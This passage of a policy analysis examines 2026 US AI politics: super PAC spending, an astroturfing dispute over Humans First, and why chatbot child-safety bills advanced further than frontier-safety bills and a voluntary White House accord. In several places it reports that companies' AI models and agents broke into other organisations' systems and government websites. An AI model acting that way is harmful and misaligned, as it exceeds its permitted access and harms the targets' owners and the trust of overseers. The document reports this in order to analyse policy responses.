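Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often do not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs on Public First Action's side also supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

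Other reporting supports this. In February, NBC News found early advertisements about immigration enforcement, Trump and health care. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least seven congressional candidates in Texas who had received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs, some of it through advertisements that did not mention AI. An advertisement for an Oregon Democrat, quoted by ArcaMax, praised her for "standing up to big pharma".

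Only a few of the advertisements that reporters describe mention children, and they come from both sides. Public First Action's first advertisement, which ran in Tennessee in February, supported Blackburn's work on KOSA and her federal AI bill, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). At about the same time, its Republican super PAC was praising Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for wanting to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. Leading the Future mentioned children in an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and was running for Congress. The narrator linked him to a convicted fraudster, then asked whether he should be "shaping AI safety for our kids", according to the script quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*.

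Bores lost his primary in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks had spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. It also found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

The people who buy these advertisements presumably believe that subjects other than AI win primaries, so the campaigns are weak evidence, for either side, of what voters think about AI. A Republican who wins as a "MAGA warrior" has no mandate from voters on chatbots or frontier models. The money influences politicians more directly, because a member of Congress who has seen $21 million spent on one primary will think harder before sponsoring or opposing an AI bill.

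After the November elections, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost. But Republicans did badly generally, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes AI's part in the results mainly to anger about data centres. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for the industry-backed side in the first twelve competitive races decided, though her figures combine AI and cryptocurrency money. The results don't show whether voters supported child safety rules.

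### The charge of a false grassroots movement

Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do the most good with their money. Some of its members think that means preventing catastrophes, including ones caused by AI, and they have paid for much of the research and advocacy on the subject. David Sacks complained about the movement's "propaganda money" in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

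In March 2026, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel made that complaint more specific in his newsletter, The Dossier. He argued that Humans First was "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists had built to win conservative support for AI regulation. Sacks shared the article, and his post drew more than 21 million views. In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network* (Curtis, 2026) made a similar case in Townhall, a conservative news site.

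Few people in this dispute are neutral, so each factual claim is best judged separately. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, one of the pro-industry groups that Sacks backed, and Curtis relies partly on material from the Innovation Council. Transformer, which has published the fullest account of Humans First, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the effective altruist funder at the centre of the charge.

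Schachtel is right about who founded the group. Fox News reviewed the incorporation records and found Center for AI Safety staff on them, and Transformer reports the same. The declaration's list of endorsers also shows the Center for AI Safety as the affiliation of Jeremy Ornstein, who helped run the Manhattan meeting for Humans First.

He is also roughly right that the center received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. Transformer reports more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The center then lent Humans First its start-up money. Kremer says her group has "not taken any money" from Moskovitz, and no public record contradicts her, but the center had received millions from Coefficient Giving. She told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was.

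The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, calculated that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years. The Examiner cites this figure in a passage about attempts to influence the AI debate, but the paper says the total includes non-profit grants and left-of-centre political causes, so it does not measure spending on AI policy.

The claim of concealment is partly true. Schachtel found nothing about the founders on the group's website. But Ornstein confirmed the loan, and the center's role in starting the group, when NBC News asked him that same week for *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Curtis's claim of a "hidden" network is less convincing. Her main example is a chapter of the Illinois Green Party that organised one of the July protests, but Humans First had listed it on its own website. The group had invited local organisations to sign up, and opponents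 of data centres come from every party. At a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, which drew more than 30 people, hardly anyone Transformer spoke to knew much about Humans First beyond its name.

Fox News also found that several of the protests were very small. Their size weakens both Kremer's claim to lead a mass movement and the idea that the operation is lavishly funded. Gates (2026), who used to organise such groups, says in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that donors have left them "very underfunded" compared with other AI safety work. Gates was asking for money at the time, so this is not disinterested evidence either.

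Schachtel's most serious claim is that the whole effort is about censorship, but he offers little to support it. He cites no proposal from Humans First to restrict political speech, and the declaration says that AI must not curtail freedom of speech. The group's May letter, published after his piece, would have given him a better argument. A president who approves each powerful model before release could use that power to demand changes to its output, and conservatives might object to the next president's demands.

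Those accused deny that anyone is using them. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," Allen told NBC News. The Center for AI Safety wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", although it had accepted more than $10 million from an effective altruist funder. Kremer said she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier.

### Where the beliefs came from

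Even if every claim about money were correct, it would show only who funded an organisation, and people can accept money for work they already wanted to do. Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits, wrote in 2021 that there was "nothing inherently wrong" with conservatives taking funds from liberal sources, but he worried about those who then changed their positions. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* quotes him as a warning, but whether a group changed its positions after taking the money is a sensible test to apply here.

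Conservatives were clearly concerned about children and technology before Humans First or Public First Action existed. Republican legislatures began passing children's technology laws in 2022, and the fight over the moratorium also came before either group. Allen had his slogan before he and the center began planning an organisation. Schachtel allows that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine and go back years. He says the coalition's organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." That amounts to accusing the organisers of opportunism, a much less serious charge than running a front.

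The funding's effect on views of frontier risk is harder to judge. By spring 2026 the Institute for Family Studies had taken the Future of Life Institute's grant for AI work and endorsed a ban on superintelligence. The grant may have broadened the think tank's agenda, or the funder may have picked a group that was already moving in that direction. Toscano's objections to artificial friends and priests suggest the second, at least in part, because they follow from religious and moral views that he would not have learned from an AI-risk group. But the money probably let the think tank do more work on AI, and it led to regular contact with people who worry about catastrophe.

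### Transhumanism and catastrophe

Toscano welcomed the declaration by accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanism is the belief that technology can free people from the limits of the human condition. Allen thinks it should alarm Christians in particular, because it places human invention above God's creation. The declaration, written with such readers in mind, condemns in its preamble an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and one of its principles rules out legal personhood for AI.

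People in AI-risk groups more often worry first that an AI system nobody can control could kill a great many people. Allen, who has never accepted that forecast, told Transformer that he found the warnings of those he calls "doomers" exaggerated but compelling enough to build a movement on. Jason Hausenloy, who works on policy at the Center for AI Safety, described the common ground in populist terms: "We don't want the elite to go and make all these decisions."

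Both sides can ask for the same thing for now, but they would disagree if researchers solved the safety problem. The declaration's ban on superintelligence would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was controllable and the public strongly supported it. That would satisfy many who fear a catastrophe, but not Toscano, who would object to an artificial friend even if it worked perfectly. Someone who cares mainly about extinction could accept companion chatbots for teenagers with decent safeguards, and might give up those safeguards in exchange for rules on frontier models.

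Some critics outside the right share the religious conservatives' suspicion. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Anthropic's $40 million gives that argument some force, because pro-family groups that distrust every large technology company now have allies whose biggest known donor is an AI company.

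## Frontier safety bills compared with child safety bills

Pro-family groups and AI-risk groups both wanted Congress to act in 2026, but child safety bills got further than frontier safety bills. Two Senate committees approved chatbot bills for minors, and the House passed chatbot rules as part of the KIDS Act. No frontier safety bill seems to have reached a committee vote, even though AI companies admitted in September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. At the end of the month, the White House settled for a voluntary accord with six companies.

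### Hawley's evaluation bill

Hawley has written both kinds of bill. On 29 September 2025, a month before he introduced the GUARD Act, he and Blumenthal proposed the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Within 90 days of becoming law, it would create a programme at the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to give the department information about a system before deploying it. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, puts the fine for refusing at $1 million a day or more. The largest fine in the GUARD Act is $250,000.

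The tests in Hawley and Blumenthal's AI evaluation bill would cover the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley introduced the bill less than two weeks after he heard Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testify about their sons, but he did not present it as a bill for children. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by his office, describes a programme concerned with national security, civil liberties and workers.

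The Senate sent the evaluation bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and it was still there in June 2026. The GUARD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley is a member and Grassley was willing to hold a vote. The choice of committee may therefore explain part of the difference in how far the two bills advanced, regardless of senators' views on the risks.

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote, but none followed. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley was milder with reporters, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

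### The Senate draft on catastrophic risk

A more powerful group of senators, made up of Cruz, Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, was negotiating another bill. Nobody has published its text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what aides and a lobbyist told Reuters about it.

The Senate draft would put a duty of care on the developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, which Cruz described as biological and nuclear threats. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Suppose a developer's tests showed that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The frontier laws in California and New York require the company to disclose how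 it assesses such a risk, whereas the Senate draft would let an official stop the release.

It is surprising that Cruz would consider this power, since he had spent much of 2025 trying to suspend state AI laws. The draft would also override those laws, which partly explains his interest. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

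On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and January.

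Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI that he had planned to hold before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The committee approved KOSA and the CHATBOT Act that month. This is the clearest case of child safety taking time that Congress might have spent on frontier risk. The cancellation may have had little effect on the frontier bill, because the negotiators still had no agreement seven weeks later.

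### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

On 29 September Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who also sponsors the GUARD Act, asked the Senate to pass a frontier bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. The Take It Down Act passed the Senate that way in 2025.

Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers of frontier models would have to:

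- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place; and
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible". Cruz objected that it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also said that Congress should not legislate hastily and that any federal standard had to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

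The complaint about haste was fair, because Warner's bill did not yet have a number. The complaint about authority is harder to reconcile with Cruz's own draft, which would let the government block a release, though the right to go to court might meet his concern. His demand about state laws is the most revealing, because he was willing to regulate chatbots for children in the CHATBOT Act without broad preemption but wanted it in any frontier law.

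Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, did no better with a narrower proposal to require a company-controlled "kill switch" for shutting down a model. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that it was the only idea achievable before the midterms and that he would seek unanimous consent for it on 16 September. According to Lau and colleagues, Republican senators blocked quick passage of two AI safety bills that month. One was Warner's, and the other may have been Kennedy's.

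### The White House accord

While Warner was asking the Senate to act, the heads of the largest AI companies were having lunch with Trump. That afternoon Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord has four layers of controls and creates no new legal requirements.

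Trump announced a task force to oversee AI, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. The dates below come from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

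| Layer | What the company undertakes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangerous abilities, including in cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and stop them hacking other systems | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | 31 December 2026 |
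| Board committee | Receive reports from the other three and see that the company acts on them | First reviews in January 2027 |

None of these commitments is specifically about children. The accord covers much of what Warner and Hawley wanted companies to examine, but the companies choose their own auditors and the findings go to their own boards. A company that missed a deadline would not be fined, although Trump called the promise "morally binding."

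Supporters gave several reasons for preferring a promise to a statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-police" and could slow down if they wished, but that a government halt to development would make America lose its lead over China. Earlier in the month, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". When reporters asked why the executives deserved trust, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Republican senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress could turn some into law.

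Tillis's argument has some merit, since no settled standards yet exist for testing whether a model will escape control. The accord leaves his second step open, stating that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

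Senator Schatz doubted that companies approaching record stock market listings would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. However, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models without being legally required to, and Altman said it would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Voluntary restraint evidently happens, but a later board or chief executive could end it without asking anyone.

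### How supporters of the GUARD Act treated the frontier bills

The Senate has not held a recorded vote on any of these frontier bills, so the evidence comes from sponsorship, objections and public statements. The table covers senators who sponsored the GUARD Act or sit on the committee that approved it unanimously.

| Senator | On children and chatbots | On frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R) | Wrote the GUARD Act | Wrote the evaluation bill and supports mandatory testing |
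| Blumenthal (D) | Sponsors the GUARD Act and KOSA | Wrote the evaluation bill with Hawley |
| Warner (D) | Sponsors the GUARD Act | Wrote the bill requiring 45 days' access |
| Blackburn (R) | Sponsors the GUARD Act and KOSA | Put rules for advanced AI in her March draft, then left them out of the June package |
| Cruz (R) | Let the GUARD Act through committee and wrote the CHATBOT Act | Negotiated the Senate draft and blocked Warner's bill |
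| Klobuchar (D) | Sits on the committee | Negotiated the Senate draft |
| Kennedy (R) | Sits on the committee | Proposed a kill switch under company control |
| Tillis (R) | Sits on the committee | Wants the industry to set rules first |

The Democrats in the table supported both child safety and frontier safety bills. Among Republicans, only Hawley is firmly committed to government testing. The GUARD Act's five other Republican sponsors (Britt, Lee, Cotton, Lankford and Ricketts) did not join him when he introduced the evaluation bill, and Roll Call names only Democrats as speaking in support of Warner's bill.

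The other Republicans do not necessarily oppose all frontier rules. Several had ideas of their own, and Cotton and Ricketts have concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China, which they also regard as a matter of AI security. But a Republican senator's vote for a child safety bill was a poor predictor of what that senator would accept on frontier models. Kennedy and Cruz let through a bill with criminal penalties for chatbot companies, but one then proposed a switch that the companies would control, and the other blocked a safety board.

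### Which AI risks are law

Congress has passed one statute aimed at a specific harm from AI to the public, the Take It Down Act, which also covers images made without AI. The states have legislated far more. The table leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those on negligence, except in the case of fraud, which is covered mostly by general laws.

| Risk | Federal law | State law | Main sponsors |
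|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to minors from chatbots | None; House and Senate committee bills | At least twenty laws since 2025 | Both parties |
| Sexual deepfakes | Take It Down Act (2025) | Laws in most states | Both parties |
| Fraud using AI | General fraud and consumer law; limits on robocalls cover AI voices | General fraud law, plus some rules on disclosing AI, as in Utah and California | Both parties |
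| Jobs | None | A few limits on how employers use AI, as in California and Illinois | Democrats |
| Catastrophic misuse | None; voluntary accord | SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York | Democrats |
| Loss of control | None; voluntary accord | The same two laws | Democrats |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on the day Hawley introduced his evaluation bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of their assessment when they release a new model. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up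 to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came from State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, the Democrat whom Leading the Future later spent heavily to defeat. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it the week after Trump's order against state AI laws, in return for changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Hochul's changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, so neither state can block a model as the Senate draft proposed.

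Conservatives led neither effort, though Fiefia copied much of SB 53 for HB 286 in Utah. In September 2026, California added two laws to its frontier rules, on certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors. According to Lau and colleagues, Newsom signed 13 child online safety bills that month, including the chatbot law named after Adam Raine, which also requires outside audits of child safety.

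Voters' worries poorly explain the pattern in the table. Job losses rank near the top of Americans' concerns about AI, yet the few laws on work mostly cover how employers use it to manage people. California's No Robo Bosses Act, for example, stops employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or dismiss workers, but doesn't help people whose jobs disappear. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, a ban on superintelligence was almost as popular as protecting children from manipulative AI.

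### Victims with names

The evidence has weakened for the usual explanation, that legislators respond to people they can picture. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment in which people gave more than twice as much to charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about hunger affecting millions. But in 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley reviewed many studies and found a small average effect, and in 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the original experiment and did not find the effect.

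Donating a few dollars is also very different from writing a law. Hearings offer more direct evidence, and Hawley, Leek and Fiefia all argued for their bills with stories of particular boys. Supporters of frontier bills had no such story in September. OpenAI's agents had got into government websites, which alarmed security officials, but there was no bereaved family to testify. Schatz told reporters that senators should return to Washington before the election if a "catastrophic event" occurred. Otherwise, he thought Congress should take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

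But named victims have not been enough to produce federal law. Parents have campaigned for KOSA since 2022, and Congress has never passed it. An argument made in 1993 by the political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram may explain why. They argued that legislators see children as sympathetic but politically powerless, and so tend to express concern for them while passing weak policy. The GUARD Act fits that description, since it won a unanimous committee vote and then went months without floor time.

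Fraud also fits this explanation poorly. Its victims are easy to find, and many are elderly people whom legislators want to protect, yet Congress has passed no special law on AI fraud. One reason is that fraud is already a crime, whatever tools the fraudster uses.

### Legal models and the choice of a regulator

Legislators writing chatbot bills could borrow age checks, parental consent and a duty of care from earlier technology laws. Those writing frontier bills had fewer precedents in 2024, but they have more now. Fiefia and Yager both worked from SB 53, and the Senate negotiators adopted a duty of care much like the one Blackburn and Blumenthal had proposed for social media.

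Frontier bills still lack an agreed regulator. Hawley would have the Energy Department test models, while Warner would create a board in the Commerce Department. Representative Trahan also favours Commerce, so that the work happens "out in the open where the public can see it", away from the national security agencies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down, while Kennedy would leave that power with the companies.

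This disagreement reflects a difference between the two problems. An attorney general can read a chatbot's messages to a 15-year-old and ask a jury whether they were acceptable. Judging whether an unreleased model might help someone build a weapon requires specialists, expensive equipment and access to the model, and whoever does it gains power over an industry. Conservatives who distrust new agencies can much more easily support a law that sends a company to court than one that creates an AI safety board. This is the best explanation for why the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar stalled, although their dispute over testing may not have been the only cause.

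### Organised parents and accepting companies

Parents have given child safety bills an advantage that is hard to buy. By June, Public First Action had raised roughly eight times what the Alliance for a Better Future planned to spend in the year, yet frontier rules had done less well than this funding gap would suggest. Maurine Molak could go to Washington repeatedly as a mother, and no senator could dismiss her as a lobbyist. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, has found that dramatic events lead to new policy mainly when organised groups are ready to use them. Bereaved parents had built such groups over several years, largely in response to social media, before companion chatbots became popular.

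AI-risk groups were trying to build something similar. On 15 September they had an audience at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, where the speakers included Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a left-wing independent. But parents' influence also had limits. Their support could not save HB 286, and the White House negotiators kept them out of the KOSA talks.

Industry acceptance only partly explains why child safety bills have fared better than frontier safety bills. Google helped shape several state chatbot bills, which probably made them easier to pass. But AI companies were also unusually open to frontier rules in September, and their support did not produce a bill. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) names OpenAI as the company most supportive of the Senate talks, and tech CEOs called for regulation that month (PBS News, *Tech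 CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Trump found the executives' appeals suspicious and asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

The industry was divided. Meta, Nvidia and the investors behind Leading the Future had not joined Amodei's call to slow down. Companies that accept federal frontier rules also tend to want them to replace state laws, which revives the preemption dispute that defeated earlier bills.

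### What the White House would tolerate

White House tolerance is the explanation with the best direct evidence, at least for Republican-led states. In Tennessee and Nebraska, the White House's objections eased after Yager and Storer removed or narrowed the frontier provisions in their bills. Each bill kept the same sponsor and legislature, so comparing it before and after the change comes close to isolating the effect of the administration's opposition. In California, where a Democratic governor had no reason to please Trump, both frontier safety and child safety laws passed.

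Still, outside pressure influenced the White House's position. Trump added child safety to the exemptions in his order after pro-family groups protested. The administration tolerated chatbot laws partly because parents and conservative organisations had made it politically risky to oppose them. AI-risk groups had not yet done the same for frontier rules, although the accord suggests that the hacking incidents had begun to make opposing those rules risky too.

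This explanation also fits the states better than Congress. The White House had offered to support KOSA, but House Republican leaders still refused its duty of care. Hawley's evaluation bill had already sat in committee for almost a year when Trump denounced fears of AI as a hoax.

### After the November election

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the answers may reflect concern about electricity bills more than fear of rogue models or concern for children.

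The change will mostly affect who sets the Senate's agenda. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat, would normally succeed him. She wants strong federal standards with independent testing and opposes overriding state laws in exchange for weak standards. Hawley's evaluation bill and Warner's safety board proposal should have a better chance of a committee vote under her than under Cruz. Thune will no longer decide which bills reach the Senate floor.

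To pass a law, Democrats will still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoes a bill, they will need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach two-thirds of each chamber. KOSA had 75 Senate co-sponsors in August, enough for the Senate to override a veto if they all kept their seats and still supported it. The White House had in any case been willing to sign it in return for the right concessions. House Republican leaders, who resisted the duty of care, will no longer be able to keep it from a vote.

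Frontier safety bills start from a much weaker position than child safety bills. Hawley is the only Republican senator who has clearly backed mandatory testing by the government, and Trump has promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. Trump might accept a frontier law that overrode state laws, but that is the concession Cantwell is least likely to make. The accord may give hesitant Republicans a reason to wait to see whether the auditors do their work. That reason will weaken if companies miss the December and January deadlines.

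Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally want heavier regulation than Republicans, but that both parties are divided. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who is set to become Speaker, has left open the possibility of a special House committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction.

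State law may change sooner. Democrats won full control of six more states, where legislators can copy SB 53 with little fear of pressure from the White House, though the Justice Department could still sue the states. They also won the attorney general's office in several states, including Georgia, Iowa and Texas. Republican legislators in Georgia and Iowa had put the attorney general in charge of enforcing their chatbot laws, as Texas did for its app store law. Democrats will now decide how to enforce these laws. Some conservatives had opposed KOSA because a future Democratic administration might use that kind of discretion against them.
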